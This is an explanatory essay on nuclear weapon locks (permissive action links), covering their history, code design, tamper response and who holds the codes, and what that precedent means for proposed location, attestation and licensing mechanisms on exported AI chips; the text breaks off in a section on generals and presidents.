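# Why nuclear weapon locks bind subordinates but not the owning state, and what this means for AI chips

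## What a nuclear weapon lock is, and what is proposed for AI chips

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons in Europe in 1962, so that bombs and missiles on allied soil could not be used without a code from American commanders. AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, raise a similar problem. The American government restricts exports of the most powerful ones, but once a chip has left the country, neither the seller nor the government can reliably tell who has it. Some researchers and members of Congress want chipmakers to build in functions that would report a chip's location or stop it working without permission. The nuclear lock is a natural precedent for these proposals.

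Analysts disagree about how much the precedent is worth. Some argue that PALs worked because the state that owned the weapons wanted the locks and kept the secrets, which makes PALs a poor guide to chips whose locks must constrain the owner or host government. Others hold that PALs did bind foreign states, or that chip mechanisms can work without any one state holding the secrets. All of these views depend on what the lock does, who controls it, and whom it is meant to constrain.

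### The official definition

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a permissive action link (PAL) as a device in or attached to a weapon system that serves to "preclude arming and/or launching until the insertion of a prescribed, discrete code". Arming means readying the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system. A PAL can include cables and equipment outside the weapon. Most modern American PALs contain a switch that accepts more than one code.

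PALs belong to a wider class of measures that the department calls use control. Its current instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), defines these as measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay unauthorized use", wording already found in the department's manual chapter *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996). *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang 2019), an essay on how smaller nuclear powers command their weapons, likewise acknowledges that PALs buy time but do not make use impossible. Bypassing a lock means going around it to make the device work without its code. Designers broadly counter this with tamper response, in which interference disables the device or erases its secrets, and tamper evidence, in which interference leaves traces an inspector can find.

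The 2024 instruction also defines "unauthorized" to cover a detonation that the president has not authorised, along with theft and some lesser acts. The lock is therefore not meant to stop a detonation that the president has ordered, however reckless the order.

### Three things that are not the lock

American weapons also carry devices to prevent accidental detonation, and one of them resembles a lock. Designers enclose the parts essential to detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The gateways through the barrier are switches called "stronglinks", each of which opens only on its own pattern of long and short pulses and jams on any other. A modern weapon has two stronglinks. One needs a pattern that a person must enter and that the weapon may not store, and the other opens when sensors detect the weapon's intended flight path. Designers also place "weaklinks" near the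 stronglinks. The weapon cannot fire without these components, and they fail early under heat or damage, so a fire disables the weapon before it breaches the barrier. The design rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident.

The Department of Defense compares the stronglink to an electrical combination lock. Because the stronglink guards against accidents such as a fire in the aircraft, its combination only has to be something that lightning or a short circuit will not produce by chance, and it is usually unclassified. The PAL is instead meant to prevent unauthorized use by people, including the pilot.

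Launch codes can also be confused with PALs. Crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers all need a code from outside before they can launch. The department lists these arrangements separately from PALs, although the distinction is not clear-cut, since its own definition of a PAL mentions launching. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what happens in a missile crew's bunker. The order arrives as a message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Each crew of two opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares the codes on it with those in the message. If they match, the officers enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles, and turn their keys together at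 the appointed time. Five crews share a squadron of fifty missiles, and "votes" from two crews are enough to launch.

So a single message contains two kinds of code. Officers use the authentication codes to check that the order is genuine, but they could in principle ignore a mismatch. The hardware does not operate without the unlock codes, even if an officer is willing to proceed.

The president's own code identifies him but does not unlock weapons. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, describes a card, the "biscuit", with codes that the president uses to identify himself to the Pentagon before giving an order. He needs nobody's agreement to give it. Knight-Boyle calls it a common misconception that the president holds "the nuclear codes", because the command centre sends out the codes that unlock weapons later. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life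 in 1981, hospital staff threw his card away with his clothes, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. A stranger who found it first might have tried to impersonate the president, but could not have used it to unlock a warhead.

### Negative and positive control

A PAL is a tool for negative control, the assurance that nobody will use a nuclear weapon without authority. A state with nuclear weapons also wants positive control, the assurance that the weapon will be used when authority orders it. Arceneaux, a political scientist who studies command systems, calls this combination the always/never dilemma, because weapons should always launch on a proper order and never without one.

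The two halves of this requirement conflict because the code has to reach the weapon. If an enemy destroys the capital or jams the radio links, a locked weapon cannot be used even if every surviving official wants it used, while an unlocked weapon can still be used by any crew, loyal or disloyal. The United States has spent heavily on better communications, which make this tradeoff less severe, but the more strictly a weapon requires a code, the more the deterrent depends on the code getting through.

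Narang argues for this reason that every nuclear state gives up its negative controls at some point, by giving the people holding the weapons the practical ability to use them, whether or not the rules permit it. States differ in when they do this. British missile submarines carry everything needed for a launch, so Britain has handed over that ability in peacetime. Narang supposes that Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control until a crisis with India, and would then loosen that control early for fear that Indian attacks would cut its communications. China seems to wait longest, perhaps until after it has suffered a nuclear strike. These are inferences from strategy and open sources, since states guard the details closely, but the pressure he describes does not depend on any one case.

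"Positive control" has two meanings. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), a study of a US military instruction on testing, uses the phrase as scholars generally do, to mean the assurance that weapons can always be used. The Department of Defense also uses it to mean secure custody. Under its instruction, for example, presence near a weapon "in the absence of positive control" counts as unauthorised access. This second meaning is much closer to what scholars call negative control.

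### What the chip proposals would do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip or its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device, to report on or limit the chip's use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has done much to develop the idea. Its argument starts from the difficulty of stopping chip smuggling. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts a case that paper checks on the buyer would not have detected. A smuggler reportedly set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

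**Location verification** means checking roughly where a chip is, for example from the delay of its replies to trusted servers. A server sends a short message, the chip answers, and the round-trip time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must go there and back, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In practice it is nearer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed. The holder can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, provided the answer really came from that chip, while a slow answer proves little. The check can show that a chip is outside a forbidden country without revealing its exact address or what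 it is computing, but it does not by itself prevent anything.

Working versions of location verification exist, but customers can still choose whether to use them. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports demonstrations on H100 chips made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia has also built its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. It planned to offer this first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features than the previous two generations, according to TechInformed. The feature is part of software that monitors the health of a customer's chips, and Nvidia says the customer chooses whether to install it. The software can read data but cannot change how a chip runs,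 and Nvidia says its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. An honest operator can therefore use the tool to show where its chips are, but a smuggler can decline to install it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some form of verification compulsory for exported chips. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, legislators were still negotiating it in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. The committee text she quotes uses "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic visits by auditors, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. The law could therefore pass without adding any new function to a chip. Whether the harder options are practical is disputed. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible",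 while a congressman who sponsors the bill says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

**Remote attestation** is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The chip contains a secret key, typically installed at the factory. It computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and software, signs the fingerprint with the key, and sends the result to a remote party, who checks the signature against the maker's records. Altered software produces a different fingerprint, and an impostor without the key cannot produce a valid signature. Like location verification, attestation provides information but does not itself block any use of the chip. Another party may act on that information,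 for instance by refusing to send confidential data to a chip that fails the check.

Google already uses attestation to verify that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The proposals would extend it much further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) envisages chips that give trustworthy reports of how much computation, or which data, went into training a model, without exposing the developer's code. There is an established technique for proving which software a chip has loaded, but proving what a cluster of many thousands of chips did over several months is still a research problem.

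**An operating licence** is a cryptographic permission that must be renewed periodically, or the chip slows or stops. In the version CNAS sketches, a security module on the chip checks for a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator and blocks the chip if it finds none. In a variant called offline licensing, the licence covers a set amount of computation rather than a period of time. A meter on the chip counts down that amount, and at zero the chip slows or shuts off until it receives a new licence.

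Of the three mechanisms, this one is most like a PAL because it prevents use by withholding a code. But a PAL keeps a weapon locked through years of storage and opens it for a single occasion, while a licensed chip works every day until its licence expires. A holder who breaks with the issuer can therefore keep using the chip until then. The always/never dilemma also applies here, since a shorter licence gives the issuer tighter control but leaves an honest data centre more exposed to a lost connection or a mistake by the issuer. Some chip companies already sell licences that switch particular features on and off, but no leading AI chip ships with a licence that governs the whole device for export control. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that securing such a system would take a leading firm between eighteen months and four years, and warned that existing commercial versions are not designed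 to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

### Who stands where

A party that "controls" a weapon or chip may have any of five roles. The maker designs and builds it. The owner has title to it, and for nuclear weapons the owning state is also the one that can order the locks changed or removed. The holder physically possesses it. The host state governs the territory where it is located. The key holder has the codes or cryptographic keys that unlock it.

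A government can divide these positions among its own people. In the United States, one agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, builds the weapons and their locks, and the armed forces hold them for most of the weapons' lives. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with access to the secret files on bypass scenarios from the two-person teams that may come near a weapon.

| Case | Maker | Owner | Holder | Host state | Key holder |
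|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missile crew | US government | United States | The crew | United States | US high command |
| West German squadron with American bombs | US government | United States | German pilots, with American guards beside them | West Germany | US commanders |
| Ukraine, 1992 | Soviet Union | Disputed between Russia and Ukraine | Former Soviet units on Ukrainian soil | Ukraine | Moscow |
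| Chip exported to a foreign data centre | American designer, usually with a Taiwanese factory | Foreign company | Data-centre operator | Foreign state | Nobody today; the maker or a regulator under a licence scheme |
| Chip in an American AI laboratory | American designer, usually with a Taiwanese factory | The laboratory or its cloud provider | The laboratory or its cloud provider | United States | Nobody today; the maker or a regulator under a licence scheme |

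Location verification and attestation don't unlock anything, so strictly speaking they have no key holder, only someone who runs the servers and reads the replies. An operating licence would create a key holder, and it would be someone other than the party that paid for the chip. In the first two rows of the table, the owner and the key holder are the same state. In Ukraine's case, the Ukrainian and Russian governments disagreed about who owned the weapons, while the codes stayed in Moscow.

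## How the lock resists someone who has the weapon

A nuclear weapon's lock matters when guards and fences have failed to keep someone away from the weapon, or when that person is one of the guards. How well the lock works then depends on who the person is and how long they can keep the weapon.

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things a lock might achieve, in order of technical difficulty. His memo is attached to Kennedy's order to fit locks to weapons in NATO commands, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The easiest goal was to stop a single deranged person. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, and the third was to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle. The hardest was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that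 had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would certainly deter the troops holding the weapons. He did not think it could fully protect a weapon that a foreign power had seized. That would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed such a mechanism. The United States therefore began installing PALs knowing that another state might be able to bypass them.

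### From three digits to twelve

The earliest locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Some mechanical locks covered a socket, so nobody could insert the plug needed to arm the weapon. Later ones had longer combinations, which allowed split knowledge, where two people each learned half and neither could open the lock alone. The State Department's declassified list *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) gives five digits for the mechanical locks on nuclear artillery shells and demolition charges.

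Coded switches gradually replaced these locks. The code lengths and lockouts below come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997). Its list has no category E.

| Lock | Code | Wrong guesses | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 3 digits, later 5 | No limit listed | Longer versions allow split knowledge |
| A | 4 digits | No limit listed | Electromechanical switch, for missiles |
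| B | 4 digits | Later versions lock until reset | Pilots can enter the code from the cockpit; crews can change it |
| C | 6 digits | Lockout | Longer code |
| D | 6 digits, several codes | Lockout | Codes for groups of weapons, for training and for disabling |
| F | 12 digits, several codes | Lockout | Longer codes |

In the State Department list, a category D switch accepts any of six unlock codes, so one weapon can belong to several groups. A headquarters could send a code that unlocked one set of warheads and left the rest locked. Other codes let crews practise without unlocking anything, or disabled parts the weapon needs to work, which the Department of Defense calls command disablement. A crew about to lose a weapon to an advancing army could disable it so that the enemy could not fire it.

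New lock designs took a long time to reach the weapons. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reports that half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981. Claims about the best lock of a given year therefore do not describe the whole arsenal.

### Guessing the code

Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), point out that there are two ways to defeat any lock. A thief can pick it or bypass it. Picking a PAL means finding a code that it accepts, and simple arithmetic shows how hard that is. If the codes are random, then:

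chance of success = (tries allowed × valid codes) ÷ possible codes

The number of tries a real weapon allows is not public. A six-digit lock has a million possible codes, so if the weapon allows five tries and has one valid code, the thief's chance is five in a million, or 1 in 200,000. Setting a category D switch with six unlock codes raises that chance sixfold, to about 1 in 33,000. With twelve digits and one valid code, the chance falls to 1 in 200 billion.

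Without a limit on tries, the length of the code matters far more. At one guess a second, trying every code would take:

- four digits: 10,000 seconds, or under three hours
- six digits: 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days
- twelve digits: 1,000,000,000,000 seconds, or about 31,700 years

On average, a thief trying every code would succeed halfway through. A six-digit code needs the lockout, because without it the thief would get in within two weeks. Twelve digits would be enough even if the lockout failed. This assumes that nobody has chosen a predictable code, such as the eight zeros that the Air Force allegedly used on its Minuteman missiles.

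A thief facing a modern PAL has almost no chance of guessing the code. The weapon's security depends on the barrier that stops people from bypassing the lock, and on who holds the codes.

### Going around the lock

A lock can be bypassed if there is a way to use the device that avoids the part the lock blocks. Bellovin concludes that a designer should find the one path that every use of the device must take, and block that. Someone with the weapon on a workbench can look for a way around the lock, and Stein and Feaver write that designers saw this from the start as the real challenge.

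*Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), by Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, describes locks under development at two American laboratories. Sandia had a simple combination lock that would be ready that autumn for the Jupiter missiles in Europe. It was not designed to protect against tampering, and would add two to four hours to the work of an intruder who could take the warhead apart. Livermore was working on a much more complex system that would also protect against tampering, sabotage and the theft of a complete weapon, but it would take several years to perfect and could not be added to old weapons.

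A delay of a few hours is useful on a guarded base because the lock only has to hold until forces arrive to recover the weapon. The Department of Defense requires its forces to take "any and all actions necessary" to regain a lost weapon immediately. The same lock would achieve little against the army of the country where the weapon is based if that army could keep the weapon for a month.

From 1961, according to Stein and Feaver, Livermore's scientists worked on making the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL, rather than on making the lock indestructible. An indestructible lock would have to withstand every tool the holder could bring, for as long as the holder had the weapon. Ruining the weapon is easier, because a nuclear detonation needs many parts to work in a precise order. The protective system only has to detect the interference and ruin one essential part before the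 holder can disable the system.

By 1964 the laboratory had shown that this could work, and designers later built it into weapons with category D and F locks. Tampering or entering too many wrong codes disables these weapons until the factory rebuilds them. This is called tamper response, and the Department of Defense calls the equipment an active protection system. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter in a security engineering textbook, explains that the method varies between weapons. Some mechanisms destroy components, and others set off the conventional explosive unevenly, which scatters plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion.

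Tamper response also creates problems for the weapon's owner. Technicians have to open the weapon for maintenance, so they need a separate code to switch the protection off, and somebody must guard that code too. A device that can ruin a weapon might also do so by mistake. Weapons scientists, officials and outside experts discussed this problem at a 2012 meeting, summarised in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013). Engineers must show both that a feature meant to prevent an explosion will work and that the weapon will still explode when ordered. They treat the reliability of the nuclear explosive package, the core of the weapon, as 100 percent, and they can no longer check a change to it with a nuclear test.

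By the time of the workshop, the National Nuclear Security Administration had considered adding further self-disabling features to weapons during refurbishment. One proposed system would have prevented an unauthorised implosion even if the high explosive went off. This suggests that the existing protection could be improved, at least in some weapons.

### How strong is the barrier?

Stein and Feaver make the strongest claim about modern PALs. They report the belief that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the technical capability of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. Anderson quotes this passage as the designers' target. Thirty years later, Feaver (2017) still told the Senate that the lock made a weapon "inert" to a thief.

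Officials have been more cautious. Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in 1976 that PALs were meant "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". The 1996 Department of Defense manual describes them as devices that "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts". Many older locks were still in service when Miller spoke, which may explain some of his caution, but the manual came nine years after Stein and Feaver's book.

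The experts at the 2012 workshop also disagreed. Some thought it impractical to expect weapons to protect themselves, and said planners should assume a thief could use any stolen weapon to cause a nuclear explosion. Others thought PALs and the arming sequence would make this difficult. Active and retired scientists from all three American weapons laboratories attended, but the Union of Concerned Scientists summary does not attribute views to individuals, so it is unclear how far the laboratories' staff disagreed.

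Some of the disagreement may be about what the lock has to prevent. Stein and Feaver's claim is about detonating the weapon as built. A PAL doesn't protect the plutonium or highly enriched uranium once someone has taken the weapon apart, and a state with weapons expertise might be able to build a new bomb from that material, even if the original weapon is ruined. The National Nuclear Security Administration has considered designs with less highly enriched uranium so that a thief would have less to work with.

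Anderson writes that designers assume a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its own technicians, to get one that worked. A modern PAL would probably defeat a thief without a weapons laboratory, but no public evidence shows how well it would resist a laboratory with several weapons and several years to study them.

Much of what outsiders write about the mechanism is guesswork, because the designs are secret. After gathering technical reports and declassified documents, Bellovin concluded, "I still don't know anything definite on how PALs work". His best guess is that the lock sits behind a tamper-resistant skin and interrupts an electrical path that the detonators need. A declassified proposal from 1961 supports this for the early locks. It describes a coded switch in an inaccessible part of the weapon that would keep the arming circuits disconnected until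 it received the right code. Outsiders don't know whether the code on a modern weapon also decrypts information needed for detonation, exactly what sets off the tamper response, or how often it would go off by accident.

Bellovin also infers that the lock does not contain the secret needed to arm the weapon, so taking the lock apart would not reveal it. This would explain why even full drawings might not help a thief. The PAL would also differ from a chip built for remote attestation, which has to contain its signing key. But Bellovin bases this inference on published work on safety devices. His judgement that nobody can bypass a category F lock also comes from open literature, including Stein and Feaver's book, so it adds little independent support to their claim.

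Secondary accounts can also get simpler facts wrong. Anderson, for example, presents Kennedy's order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the order is dated 6 June of that year.

### Who holds the codes

The same lock can give a government tight control or almost none, depending on who holds the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the combinations, including the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready for use as it was without a lock, and that officer would be just as able to release it. Taylor complained that the laboratories were designing PALs without knowing which level of command would hold the codes.

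Keeping the codes in the capital gives the most control, but an enemy could destroy the capital. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, Pentagon research official Marvin Stern warned at a 1961 briefing that a few weapons on Washington, Omaha and Norfolk could eliminate the top commanders and prevent the order to attack from ever going out. Stern had found that the military was not worried, because officers assumed that bomber commanders would realise a war had begun and attack on their own initiative. A PAL prevents commanders from doing this without the code.

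The United States therefore spread the codes more widely. Bellovin reports that air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form, and that the message authorising an attack could contain the key to decrypt them. Storing the codes at the bases puts them closer to the weapons, but gives the government more places to guard.

Another way to manage the tradeoff is to require several people to act together. At the 1961 briefing, officials thought requiring separate signals from NATO's supreme commander, the United States and the host country would be perfectly feasible. But each extra signal adds a chance that one won't arrive. Suppose each of three key holders independently has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack and getting their signal through, and a 1 percent chance of betraying the system.

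| Rule | Chance a proper order gets through | Chance of betrayal succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| One particular holder | 90% | 1% |
| All three holders | 73% | 1 in a million |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 0.03% |

Requiring any two of the three is better on both counts than relying on one holder. Simply cutting the code into pieces is a poor way to do this. If two officers each hold half of a twelve-digit code, one dishonest officer has only six digits left to guess. Secret sharing, which the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979, avoids this problem. Anderson explains it with a line on a graph. Suppose the code is 7, and the line is:

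y = 7 + 3x

The three officers receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. An officer with a single point cannot tell which of the many lines through it is the right one. Practical schemes use much larger numbers, and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so one point reveals nothing about the code. Anderson writes that fear of a Soviet strike on American leaders helped inspire this work, but how far the United States uses such schemes for PAL codes is not public.

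The percentages in the table also depend on the holders acting independently, but in practice people rely on one another. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours, after ground crew loaded them onto a bomber by mistake. Several people should have checked the missiles, but as Anderson recounts, each check failed or never happened.

A technician servicing a weapon might learn its code, so if every weapon had the same code, one leak would expose the whole arsenal. But giving each weapon its own code would require headquarters to send thousands of codes in wartime. Anderson describes a compromise in which small batches share a code, and headquarters can derive each batch's code from a master. It must be impractical to calculate the master from a batch's code, since a technician might learn one. The master must also be much longer than twelve digits, because someone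 trying to recover it could test guesses on a computer, with no lockout to limit the number of attempts.

Anderson writes that American systems now use public-key cryptography for this purpose, which involves separate public and private keys. In 2004, Bellovin found no sign of it in deployed PALs, although engineers had built a prototype in the late 1980s. Anderson's account is sixteen years newer, so the system may have changed, but he gives no details that would show whether it did.

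Codes also become less secret with use. If commanders release codes in a crisis and then stand the weapons down, many people may know how to unlock them. Crews can change the codes on later PALs in the field, and according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive they usually do so on a regular schedule. But they need access to the weapon to do this, so a state that loses a weapon has to rely on the last code it set.

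## The case that the locks worked because the owning state wanted them

A missile crew cannot fire until someone sends it a code, while the government that owns the missile can change the code, redesign the lock or take it out. Sceptics of the nuclear precedent start from this difference. Their argument has five steps:

1. A lock binds a party only if that party lacks the code, cannot bypass the lock, and cannot order anyone to remove it.
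2. American missile crews, pilots and field commanders met all three conditions.
3. The United States itself met none of them, since it owned the codes, the laboratories that designed the locks and the factories that built them.
4. The locks therefore bound the state's subordinates and left the state free. They worked because the state wanted to bind its subordinates.
5. A chip lock that has to constrain the government holding its keys, or a state that makes its own chips, has no precedent in the PAL.

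Under this argument, a lock can also stop a foreigner. A host country's soldier who grabs a bomb lacks the code too, and probably cannot bypass the lock before American troops arrive. But the argument implies that no lock can hold against whoever has the codes, the laboratories and the authority to use them.

Each of the three conditions can fail on its own. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, a message to a cryptographers' mailing list, describes a control that failed only because people could bypass it. A Minuteman launch centre has two keyholes several metres apart, too far for one officer to reach both in the few seconds allowed. From what he has read, every launch officer independently found a way to turn both keys alone, by fastening a spoon to one key, tying a string to the spoon, and pulling the string while turning the other key.

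### What the services accepted

If locks depend on the owning state's consent, they should appear where they serve that state's interests and nowhere else. The American record mostly fits this pattern, although the armed forces and the White House often disagreed about what those interests were.

The military resisted PALs for years. Officers feared that a malfunction or a missing code would leave them with useless weapons in a war, and they wanted to keep their independence. Their resistance was also political. Bellovin writes that senior generals thought Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. He thinks they misread it. The order came from worries about host countries, which a congressional inspection of NATO bases had sharpened, and from worries that Warsaw Pact troops might overrun a base before anyone could use or evacuate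 its weapons.

According to Stein and Feaver, the military came to accept the locks because locked weapons could be spread more widely. Weapons in a few guarded depots are easy to control, but an enemy who knows where the depots are can destroy them all at once. Moving the weapons to many small sites protects them from such an attack, but each new site is another place where someone might seize one. Locks let commanders disperse the weapons and worry less about losing control of them. The services gave up some independence in return for an arsenal that was more likely to survive an attack.

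Even so, installation was slow. Two years after Kennedy's order, the plans were still changing. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) concerns a modified programme, with requirements for each year to 1966. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, discovered that many tactical weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant for the battlefield, had no PAL. The services took two more years to finish installing them.

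The Navy mostly did without PALs. A PAL at sea would have added little security, because no foreign troops have custody of weapons on an American ship and an invading army is unlikely to capture them. It might also have kept missiles from firing when ordered, because a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio. The Navy did put PALs on some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, but activated them only when the weapons came ashore. For its missiles, it relied on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew.

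According to Knight-Boyle, until 1997 submarine crews were technically able to launch their missiles after losing contact with their commanders. That year, the Department of Defense finished fitting the missiles with a coded control device. So for 35 years after Kennedy's order, step 2 of the argument was false for some of the most important weapons in the arsenal. The broader claim about consent still holds, because the owning state left the submarines without a lock after judging that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

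Even a weapon with a PAL may be unlocked the whole time it is deployed. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that technicians unlock the PALs on the warheads of land-based and submarine missiles before mounting them. The PAL protects these warheads against theft in storage and transit, and codes in the launch system take over afterwards. Knight-Boyle's description of the launch order includes codes for the warheads as well as the missiles, so public sources disagree. Weapons on B-1 bombers on alert were similarly unlocked before take-off, and the crew needed a separate code to release them.

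### The eight zeros

The most famous failure of an American nuclear lock involved one of these launch-system codes. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear command, recalls it in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). He asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on the Minuteman force. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential. When Blair told him that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, had set them all to 00000000, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." The launch checklist even included a step for crews to make sure nobody had dialled in any other digit.

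After press reports revived the story that the launch code was once "00000000", the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. The military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning to unlock a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Commonplace Facts (2020), a popular history site, quotes more of the reply, which describes a launch procedure using codes that the launch centres do not store.

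Blair (2015) responded with the Air Force's own manuals. The June 1973 edition pictures a panel with eight numbered thumbwheels and gives all zeros as the normal setting. A crew member enabled the missiles by turning a switch, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition has a different panel and requires the crew to dial in an unlock code before turning the switch.

SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, explains the change. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and planned to ease the extra strain by letting one of the two officers on duty sleep. It needed a technical safeguard to make up for having only one officer awake. The solution was "removing the launch enable code from the LCC" (launch control centre) and installing a panel that needed a code from the launch order.

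These documents strongly support Blair's account of what the panels contained. SAC removed the code from the launch centres in 1977, so it must have been there before, and the military's reply to Congress describes the later system. The denial may be literally true if it means that no crew ever unlocked a Minuteman to fire it in war, but Blair never said that one had.

The evidence about motives is weaker. Blair says SAC chose the zeros because it worried more about delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised launch. This fits the generals' overall attitude, but the passages he quotes from the manuals give no reason for the setting. Bellovin credits the 1977 change to Blair's complaints to Congress, while the SAC history links it to a plan to cut staff. Both could have played a part.

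Even with the code set to zeros, a launch still required keys, safes and valid authentication codes, as HuffPost pointed out. Bellovin describes the Minuteman code as a coded switch on the missile system, meant to stop the officers in the launch centre from misbehaving. It was not a PAL inside a warhead. Senior officers had the code numbers. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons assigned to NATO, so SAC did not directly disobey it, and Blair accused the Air Force only of violating its spirit.

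The episode supports the first step of the argument, because the lock bound nobody while the code was kept in the room. It also complicates the fourth step, because McNamara wanted the lock but SAC, which ran the codes and controlled the settings, did not. In practice, SAC's wishes mattered more than McNamara's, and SAC started using the lock properly once it could save money by doing so.

### Locks in other nuclear states

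The United States approached the Soviet Union about sharing PAL technology as early as 1971, but the Soviets were not interested. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote that the Soviets never had PALs of their own and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". But General Anatoli Gribkov, who took part in the Soviet deployment to Cuba in 1962, implied that Soviet weapons had technical controls at some point.

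Reed cannot be right about the whole arsenal, since by 1992 the missiles left in Ukraine depended on codes in Moscow. The two accounts may describe different weapons or different decades. Either way, the Soviets' refusal of American help doesn't show that they rejected locks, because a government might reasonably want a lock but not want its main enemy to design it.

France accepted American advice in the early 1970s but kept control of the design. Because of legal limits on sharing weapons technology, the two sides used a method they called negative guidance, in which French scientists described their work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. France could then build its own locks and set its own codes.

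Britain could have fitted PALs to its nuclear weapons but mostly chose not to. The government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended them in 1966. The Royal Navy objected that it would be insulting to suggest senior officers might disobey clear orders. Until the Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, crews armed them with a key like the one for a bicycle lock.

These governments controlled their own forces in different ways, for reasons that included geography and trust in their officers. None chose to put its own weapons under a code that another state held. This fits the argument's prediction, although a handful of countries is a small sample.

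### Destroying a missile after launch

A PAL cannot stop a missile after launch. Around 1990 some physicists, notably Sherman Frankel of the University of Pennsylvania, proposed fitting each missile with a radio receiver and an explosive charge. If a missile was launched by accident or without authorisation, its owner could send a coded signal to destroy it in flight. Test missiles already carried similar destruct systems in case they went off course.

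The main objection was that an enemy might learn the code and destroy a legitimate retaliatory strike. Supporters could answer that a long code is as hard to guess for a destruct receiver as for a lock, and that each missile could have its own code. The United States did not adopt the idea. According to Knight-Boyle, nobody can disarm or recall US long-range missiles after launch.

The objection makes more sense when one compares what a thief could do with each code. A stolen PAL code is useless without the weapon, so the owner can lose the code without immediately losing control of its arsenal. Someone who stole a destruct code could use it from a distance against the owner's missiles, perhaps many at once. States have accepted PALs much more readily than destruct systems.

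### Generals and presidents

The argument is weakest where it treats the state as a single actor. The United States government includes a president, generals, a Congress and several agencies, and one of these may want to bind another.

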